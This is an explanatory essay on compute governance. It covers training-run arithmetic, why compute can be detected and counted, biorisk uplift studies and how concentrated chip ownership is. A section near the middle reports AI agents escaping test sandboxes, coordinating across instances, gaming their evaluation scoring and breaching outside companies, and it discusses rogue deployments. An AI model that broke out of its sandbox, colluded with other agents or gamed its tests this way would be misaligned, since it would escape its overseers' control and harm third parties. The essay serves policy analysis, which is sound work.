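# Controlling large AI training runs: guards, licences and the argument that only a few actors could cause extreme harm

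## What does a large AI training run consist of, and why is it easier to control than software?

Compute governance is the idea that governments can oversee artificial intelligence by overseeing computing power, or compute. The strictest version would require the largest AI training runs to be guarded, inspected and licensed. A training run is the continuous computation that produces an AI model from data, and for the largest models it lasts weeks or months. Supporters of strict control argue that only a very large project could build an AI system capable of extreme harm, that few organisations can run such a project, and that one this large is hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by nineteen researchers from universities, research institutes and the AI company OpenAI, is the standard source for why governments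 should start with compute. Its argument is based on the physical nature of a training run.

### What goes into a run

An AI model consists mostly of weights (or parameters), the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. For a language model, the software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly more accurate. It repeats these steps trillions of times.

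Few developers publish the details of a large run, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained Llama 3, a family of models, the largest of which has 405 billion weights. Llama 3 is no longer near the frontier, but a large run still has the same parts. The data came mostly from the web. Meta's staff removed duplicates, adult sites and pages with a lot of personal information. The final mix was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in languages other than English. It came to 15.6 trillion tokens. In English, a token averages a little under four characters.

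The second ingredient is algorithms, meaning the model's architecture and the method of training it. Meta deliberately chose a standard architecture and used many small experiments to set the model's size. Each experiment took between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The final run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even the largest experiment needed less than a three-thousandth of its compute. Much of the design work therefore happens at a scale that no outsider would notice.

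A training run also needs people to prepare the data, write the algorithms and keep the hardware running. Meta's engineers logged 148 interruptions from faulty processors, 72 from the memory attached to them and 35 from network switches and cables. Their software repeatedly saved the state of every chip so that the run could resume where it had stopped.

The processors are AI chips, built for the calculations that models need. Meta ran up to 16,384 of them at once, all H100s from NVIDIA, the American company that designs most such chips. At two bytes per weight, the model alone takes up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Meta's engineers split the model across chips that had to exchange results at every step. The cluster filled a single data-centre building. Each rack held 16 chips, each pod had 192 racks, and a further layer of switches joined the eight pods. The cluster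 also had 7,500 storage servers to hold data and saved states.

Newer designs depend even more on those links. Developers have moved to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token. This saves calculation, but the groups of weights, called experts, sit on different chips. NVIDIA explains that every such layer has to send each token to its experts and collect the results, in both the forward and backward passes of training, so one slow link can delay the whole step. This is the engineering reason developers put a training run's chips close together.

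Meta used those 16,384 chips for pre-training, which is the bulk of the work. Further training, called post-training, then makes the model follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that post-training used far less compute than pre-training. Once the weights are final, anyone who has a copy can run the model to get answers or actions from it, which is called inference. Running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Inference as a whole still uses more compute than training (Amazon's cloud business put it at 90% of its machine-learning workload), but it consists of many small jobs for different users, whereas a training run is one very large job for one developer.

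### Counting the compute

A rule of thumb links the size of the model and the amount of data to the compute of the run:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. On the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. On the backward pass, the software works out how the weight contributed to the error and how to correct it, which takes about four more operations. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same split. For Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10²⁵ operations, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵.

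Under this formula, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. Researchers fit "scaling laws" to find the split that gives the best predictions for that budget. Meta's fit pointed to 402 billion parameters, and the company built a model with 405 billion, noting that at this scale small departures from the optimum make little difference to performance.

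For mixture-of-experts models, the rule counts only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists an open model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token, and 17 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4 × 10²⁵, about thirty times too much. The rule also leaves out compute used outside pre-training. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission says developers must also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

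The figure can also be calculated from the hardware, as number of chips × seconds × useful FLOP per second per chip. A report by the European Union's Joint Research Centre describes both methods. They should give the same answer, which helps anyone checking a developer's claim. The hardware formula also makes it possible to estimate from a FLOP figure how many chips a run of a given length needs, and therefore what kind of building could house them.

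### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, worked through

Lawmakers have used 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold. That is about 2.6 times the compute used to train the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which would have reached the threshold with 41 trillion tokens of training data.

Suppose that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Then:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
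- 2.9 million ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips
- 29,000 × 1.4 kilowatts per chip, overhead included ≈ 40 megawatts

These chip figures are realistic for the H100. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of FLOP per second) in the 16-bit arithmetic that Meta used. That number assumes "sparsity", in which the chip skips zeros, and is halved without it, according to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet. The peak without sparsity is therefore about 989 teraFLOPS. Meta got 400 per chip, about 40% of that peak, on 16,384 chips. The chips lose the rest of their capacity waiting for data and for other chips.

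The power figure is also plausible, though on the low side. An H100 chip alone draws up to 700 watts. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts for a complete server with eight of them, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip, before networking, storage and cooling. An allowance of 1.4 kilowatts per chip adds only about a tenth for these, and a less efficient building would draw more.

The H100 is now an old chip. NVIDIA's GB300 system holds 72 newer chips in a liquid-cooled rack, and NVIDIA's *Performance* page lists their training speeds. When 256 of these chips train DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit arithmetic, each reaches 1,635 teraFLOPS. On the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same chip reaches 748 teraFLOPS. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives the chip's power rating as 1,400 watts. The last column below doubles the chip's power draw to cover everything else that uses power, as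 the H100 calculation does. That allowance is probably generous for the newer racks.

| Chip and model | Useful teraFLOPS per chip | Chips for 100 days | Chips alone | With overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Llama 3 | 400 | 29,000 | 20 MW | 40 MW |
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3 | 1,635 | 7,100 | 10 MW | 20 MW |
| GB300, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 748 | 15,500 | 22 MW | 43 MW |

As hardware improves, a fixed number of FLOP requires fewer chips, in this example by a factor of two to four. Software adds to the effect, and NVIDIA reports a 1.5-fold gain in six months on the same GB300 rack. But developers have not responded by using fewer chips. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* (2026) reports that production runs can now span weeks or months on hundreds of thousands of chips. The run in the example would be modest today, but it would still need a substantial industrial site.

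### Why compute, and not the code or the data

Sastry and colleagues claim that compute is the only ingredient of AI with all four of these properties: outsiders can detect it, its owner can withhold it, anyone can count it, and only a few companies supply it.

The figures above make *detection* possible. Tens of thousands of chips and their power supply need a building the size of several football fields, which can cost billions of dollars and requires permits and a negotiation over grid capacity. A dataset or an algorithm leaves no such trace. However, the paper cautions that finding a data centre is not the same as finding a training run, because most large data centres do ordinary computing and the two kinds of work may look alike from outside.

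*Withholding* (the paper's word is "excludability") is possible because a chip is a physical object that somebody owns. Most AI developers rent their chips, and the company that owns them can cut a customer off, in the crudest case by unplugging the chips. A chip in use by one customer is also unavailable to others. Once a researcher publishes an algorithm, however, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. The paper gives the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

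Countability is the property that the paper states most confidently. Chips are easy to count, and each has a known maximum speed and a serial number from its manufacturer. An essay in the magazine Asterisk quotes OpenAI researchers who observed in 2020 that chips come from materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable." The talent of a research team, by contrast, has no good unit of measurement. But a count of chips gives only an upper limit on how much their owner has computed. The 29,000 H100s in the example could in principle do 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic in their 100 days, two and a half times what they deliver in practice, and their owner could also use them for something other than AI.

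*Concentration*, the fourth property, depends on the state of the industry, whereas the first three hold because chips are physical things. At the time of the paper, one Taiwanese company made most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company could build. New suppliers need many years and a great deal of money to catch up, so a government that wants to trace or restrict chips has few firms to deal with. The paper accepts that this could change.

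They also rate the other ingredients, and the finished model, on the same four scales:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Staff | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

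The paper's ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and individual cells are open to dispute. The last column says "medium" because a developer can exclude others from weights it keeps on its own servers. Yet the weights of Llama 3's largest model, which more than 16,000 chips took over two months to produce, fit on a portable hard drive. Meta put them online, making Llama 3 an open-weight model, which means that anyone may download it and Meta cannot recall the copies. Thieves could also release the weights of a model that its developer wanted to keep private.

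Proponents of controlling training runs therefore want rules on developing AI models as well as on using them. Rules on products are enough for most industries, but they argue that a regulator could not find every copy of an AI model, because each runs on so little hardware. They also argue that some harms, such as those from a design for a dangerous pathogen, would spread far beyond the computer where the model ran. Training is the last stage at which the whole operation is in one place and too big to move.

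Later writers have largely adopted this account. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites it for the rationale that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but complains that policy papers rarely ask whether engineers can build the controls they call for. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, who helped write the original paper, acknowledged weaknesses from the start in their summary of it, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. They note that several co-authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI, and say that suspicion about this is healthy. They also concede that better chips and algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability, which weakens a government's ability to detect and withhold that compute. They reply that the most capable models will still come from a few very large projects as long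 as extra compute keeps improving results. That supports the argument only if the danger comes from the most capable models of the day, and not from a fixed level of capability that takes less compute to reach every year.

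## Would extreme harm from AI require a very large project?

The case for guarding training runs assumes that only a big project could do terrible damage. If a few people with rented chips could build something that killed millions, inspectors at the largest data centres would be looking in the wrong place. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Extreme harm, such as the death of millions of people or the permanent loss of human control, needs capabilities that only the most capable AI systems have.
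2. Building such a system takes a very large training run.
3. Only large, well-funded teams can carry out such a run.
4. The projects are therefore few, and large enough for outsiders to notice.
5. Governments can therefore monitor them.

The policy could fail even if steps 3 to 5 are all true. A government might watch every large project and still miss the harm, because a smaller system caused it or because someone outside a large project used that project's system.

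### Three versions of the argument

The boldest version of this argument is in the Asterisk essay on chips, which an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity in 2023. It claims that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, are both the most dangerous type of AI and the easiest to regulate. The essay treats size as a sign of danger because larger models have broader abilities, often including some that nobody expected. The harms it considers range from disinformation and cyberattacks to an engineered pandemic and systems that humans cannot control.

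In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) is most worried about runaway superintelligence, meaning AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. He writes in the chapter *How to not build AGI* that "truly massive computations" are the only known way to make powerful and general AI. He would cap the total compute behind any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and its operating speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He thinks governments could enforce both caps through the handful of companies that make the hardware. But he concedes that the caps might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. He writes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He also accepts that better algorithms could require a lower cap or make compute largely irrelevant.

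Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would go much further. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose that nobody should own more than about eight H100 chips without monitoring. At the speed Meta got from its H100s, eight of them running for a year would do about 10²³ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of Aguirre's cap. They argue for a low limit because nobody knows where the danger starts, and they say a few hobbyists would be hampered if the limit were too low, but everyone would die if it were too high. They don't claim that a computation of this size is dangerous. They also want a ban on AI research, because the need for enormous computing power "won't last forever". They say people could study today's language models, learn something about how intelligence works, and use it to invent more efficient algorithms.

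The supporters disagree about how large a project has to be, partly because they have different dangers in mind. A frontier system (one of the most capable in existence) might escape its developer's control. A small group might misuse a frontier system that somebody else built. Or somebody might build a small specialised system, such as a tool for designing proteins. The number of people who could cause harm differs greatly between these cases.

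### A frontier system escapes its developer's control

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. It ran the tests in an environment cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off. Agents, which are models that software lets act on a computer over many steps, got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four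 private code repositories. OpenAI noticed on 19 July.

Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected ones, according to *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. That is about one run in 23,500, a low rate, but developers carry out many runs. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, in Mexico Business News, names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and dates the earliest incident to April, three months before anyone at Anthropic noticed. Meta has acknowledged a similar case, in which one of its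 models reached the internet after a mistake in the test set-up and hacked another company (MeriTalk, 2026).

These incidents support the premise that the danger lies with the most capable systems, since all of them involved models from leading developers. They also fell far short of extreme harm. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on the scoring of their test, and Anthropic's models mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation. Neither company reported a system trying to gain lasting power.

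METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has looked at how far such an escape could go. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information on how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR published the report before the Hugging Face breach, which fits these conclusions fairly well, since the agents went unnoticed for days before anyone was looking for them. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming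 months".

On this evidence, a lasting escape would take more capability than the best models had in early 2026. It would also take more than the defenders have, and they use AI too. The browser maker Mozilla fixed hundreds of security flaws with the help of Claude Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026). A model that would have been alarming two years ago now faces software that newer models have helped to repair, so the capability needed for a lasting escape should rise as the best models improve. That is the best reason to expect this danger to remain tied to very large training runs, though this isn't guaranteed, because many organisations are slow to repair their software.

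Training compute would not have singled out the research model in the Hugging Face case, though. Avcioglu reports that this unreleased model, which did most of the work, was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a threshold low enough to cover one would have covered the other. The case also supports overseeing models during training, not only before release. According to Shivam, OpenAI's agents started leaving notes for one another during training runs in May, and by the end of the month some had found a way onto the internet.

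The people who could cause this kind of harm are therefore those who train frontier models or run them with weak controls. Today that means staff at a few companies and anyone who obtains the weights. The argument that extreme harm requires a large project is strongest for this kind of harm.

### A small group misuses a frontier system

Far more people can use a frontier model than can train one. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. For deliberate misuse, a rough count of the people who could cause harm is:

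people who want to cause it × share who can get access to the model × share who would succeed with its help

This product does not include the cost of the training run. Once the model exists, the number of potential attackers is the same even if training cost a thousand times more.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI could enable ordinary people to cause extreme harm. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he writes that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He expects that if enough such people had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. He adds that people who already have expertise might do more damage than before.

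Developers control access more directly than any other factor, but they have trouble restricting it. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the general public, but Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders reached it after a chain of breaches at other companies. Few people had access, and none of these outsiders had trained anything.

AI models have become useful for hacking. METR found that agents could complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as finding software vulnerabilities, though they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Based on its own breach, OpenAI warns in its technical report that attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents. An attacker would have to pay for the computing power to run hundreds of agents, but this would cost far less than training the model.

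#### Biology on a screen

The biological evidence is harder to interpret, because the results depend on whether researchers test people at a computer or at a laboratory bench. Models do very well on the computer tasks. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* says that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. The article also describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Some three dozen leading experts scored an average of 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

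SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, later ran it on OpenAI's newest flagship before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61%, three points above the previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model did worse than its predecessor on two of the other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct step up in biological capability. The ability to answer such questions is therefore not confined to the most capable model of the day, though one would expect it to be if it depended closely on size.

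Models can also give beginners some of this ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks related to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those without one (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better than novices using them. Nearly nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

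#### Biology at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the corresponding experiment in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was not known to cause disease. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a long inventory.

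The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Planned success rate for the core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
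| Actual success rate | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Actual success rate, cell culture only | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Growing cells was easier than the researchers expected, but assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder. So few people completed all three core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimate that, for a typical task of this kind, access to AI raised the success rate by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. People with AI access also got further in the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

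The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence on whether they had a modest one. As Hong and colleagues say, it doesn't estimate the worst case. The trial was easier than a real attack because participants had a stocked laboratory and did the tasks separately, but their inexperience with both AI and biology made it harder. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

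The usual explanation for the gap between results on screen and results at the bench is tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, offer another in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA assembly task, participants first had to choose the right fragments, which takes no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 participants who requested materials as getting this right, but many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the figure of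 about 21% suggested by the original count.

Bad advice from the models explains part of this, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They expect a new trial to find a larger effect. They may well be right, but the 41% should be read with some caution because people careful enough to choose the right fragments were probably more careful at the bench too. Correct advice would not necessarily bring everyone else up to their level.

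*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. If so, inexperience is less of a safeguard than many people assume. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted by the Hindustan Times, stresses instead that producing a virus takes much more than putting genetic material into cells. The trial can't settle this, but it does show that specialists can overestimate what beginners will manage, with or without AI.

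#### What control of training can do about misuse

Knowing who trains frontier models still helps limit misuse, but only indirectly. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and cut users off, and a government that knows who the developers are can require them to do so. These safeguards have improved. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without its external filters, rarely refused one especially hazardous kind of request. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused such requests every time, as did all the versions with the public product's full safeguards.

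These safeguards don't work for an open-weight model, because its users can run it without the developer's filters. Open-weight models catch up with frontier models after a delay, so safeguards on hosted models delay misuse. Even if the premises about training are entirely correct, millions of people could therefore be able to cause harm through misuse. The difficulty of the remaining work and the small share of people who want to do it limit that number.

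### Someone builds a small specialised system

The third danger comes from biological design tools and involves no frontier model. These AI systems learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and help to design new proteins or organisms. Scientists use them to develop drugs and vaccines. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, explain how the same tools could help an attacker, for example by reducing the number of experiments needed or by making a pathogen more transmissible than any known one. They also cite a chemistry experiment in which a model for generating molecules, combined with a toxicity predictor, rediscovered known nerve agents.

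Such tools can be tiny compared with language models. RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting protein structures, has 130 million parameters. Its developers trained it for four weeks on eight V100 chips, a type that was already old in 2023. Moulange and colleagues estimate that the training used at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP and cost about $10,000.

| | Training compute | Multiple of RoseTTAFold |
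|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 |
| Largest preliminary experiment for Llama 3 | 10²² FLOP | 27 |
| Eight H100s for a year | 10²³ FLOP | 270 |
| Largest Llama 3 model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 |
| Aguirre's proposed cap | 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.7 million |

Even the strictest proposed limit, from Yudkowsky and Soares, would leave up to eight H100s unmonitored, enough to repeat the RoseTTAFold calculation in about a day and a half at the speed Meta achieved. Moulange and colleagues conclude that compute controls are impractical for tools like RoseTTAFold. They add that many different groups build these tools, often in universities, and that developers normally publish the weights. Their figures are three years old, and developers may have trained much bigger biological models since, but the small ones remain useful and available.

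The premise that extreme harm requires a large training run fails if a small tool is enough to cause it, but whether one is enough is much less clear. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute recently used the Evo models to compose complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people. Designing a virus that spreads among humans is a different problem, and the tools have large gaps there. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) tested models that predict how proteins interact and found that they failed especially badly on viral proteins. It still raises concerns about the tools, because anyone in the world can download and adapt them.

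An attacker would also have to make the design, test it and release it. Moulange and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attempt to use a biological design tool for harm. They expected the first serious risk to come from capable and well-funded groups, such as state weapons programmes or existing research facilities, and thought more groups would pose a risk as the tools became easier to use. Probably thousands of people, rather than millions, could carry out such an attack today, since it takes real expertise in biology. But they work in ordinary laboratories, which a register of large data centres would not cover.

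Frontier models may increase the number of actors who could cause extreme harm. In one of SecureBio's tests, an agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers alone. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached between 78% and 107% of the performance of the originals. A biologist with no training in machine learning might soon be able to have an agent build such a tool. OpenAI is also having outsiders test how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself, according to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. A very large training run could therefore lead to harm through a very small one, and a government that oversaw the frontier developers would have some influence over the large run but none over the small one.

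### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general form of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction for its own sake. By devastation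 he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that until physicists worked it out. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with household materials, cities would not have survived for long, even if only one person in a million wanted to do it. Controlling large projects would not have protected them.

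An AI system that made it easy to start a pandemic would be an unusual black ball, because it would be expensive to produce but cheap to use. Bostrom and supporters of compute control agree on this point. Once the system's weights were in circulation, the world would be in the same position as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, so supporters have a reason to want licences in advance rather than penalties afterwards.

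Bostrom argued only that his hypothesis is plausible, and there are good reasons to doubt that AI will confirm it. One is that few people try to cause extreme harm. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, told Transformer that anyone worried about terrorism should first ask why it is so rare. His answer is that most people don't want to do it. The article adds that those who do rarely have the skill. But if AI supplied the skill, only a lack of motive would hold people back, and even a very small fraction of the world's population is a lot of people.

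Another is that anyone with a design for a pathogen still needs DNA, equipment and time to make it, and each of these gives governments something to control besides chips. Moulange and colleagues recommend that companies selling made-to-order DNA screen their orders, that suppliers check who their customers are, and that laboratories secure their equipment. Defences can also improve. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money, is meant both to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. These measures would work against an attacker using a model of any size. They are not foolproof either, as SecureBio's tests suggest that a capable model without safeguards could help people get around DNA screening.

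Bostrom thought that if destruction became easy, preventing it might take surveillance of nearly everyone, which he knew a government could abuse. Aguirre offers compute caps as a way to avoid this, since they would burden a handful of large companies and ordinary people would hardly notice. That holds as long as anything really dangerous takes an enormous computation to make, but each improvement in algorithms means the cap has to be set lower. The limit that Yudkowsky and Soares propose is already the size of a single standard server, worth about $240,000 at the prices they give, and inspectors searching for one would have to look beyond industrial sites.

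## How few organisations can train the most capable models, and will they stay few?

A limit of eight chips would cover a great many owners, while a limit near the size of the largest training runs would cover very few organisations, because hardly any can carry out runs that large. The exact number depends on the stage at which one counts them, and on whether the limit stays at a fixed number of FLOP or rises with the best models.

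### Counting the organisations

The supply chain has the fewest companies at its start. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues call this supply chain highly inelastic, meaning that output rises slowly even when buyers offer much more money. More companies design chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, tracks chips from NVIDIA, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei.

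A few companies also own most of the finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. About three quarters of that comes from TPUs, the chips Google designs itself. These figures miss some owners, but they suggest that the boom in AI chips has so far made ownership more concentrated.

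The companies that train models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it, expressed as a number of H100 chips. The last column below compares each total with the 29,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Multiple of 29,000 |
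|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 60 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 41 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 34 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 21 |

None of these organisations puts all its compute into one training run. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final runs. But the totals are growing fast. OpenAI's total quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending.

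OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Epoch AI notes that xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of its compute. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. A government that wants to know about a training run can therefore often ask both the developer and the company that rents it the hardware. Some of these hardware providers compete with the developers they supply.

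The largest sites have far more power than the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the example needs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene about 824. Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The example run needs about 40 megawatts with H100s, so New Carlisle could power about 25 such runs at once, or finish one in about four days using the whole site. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

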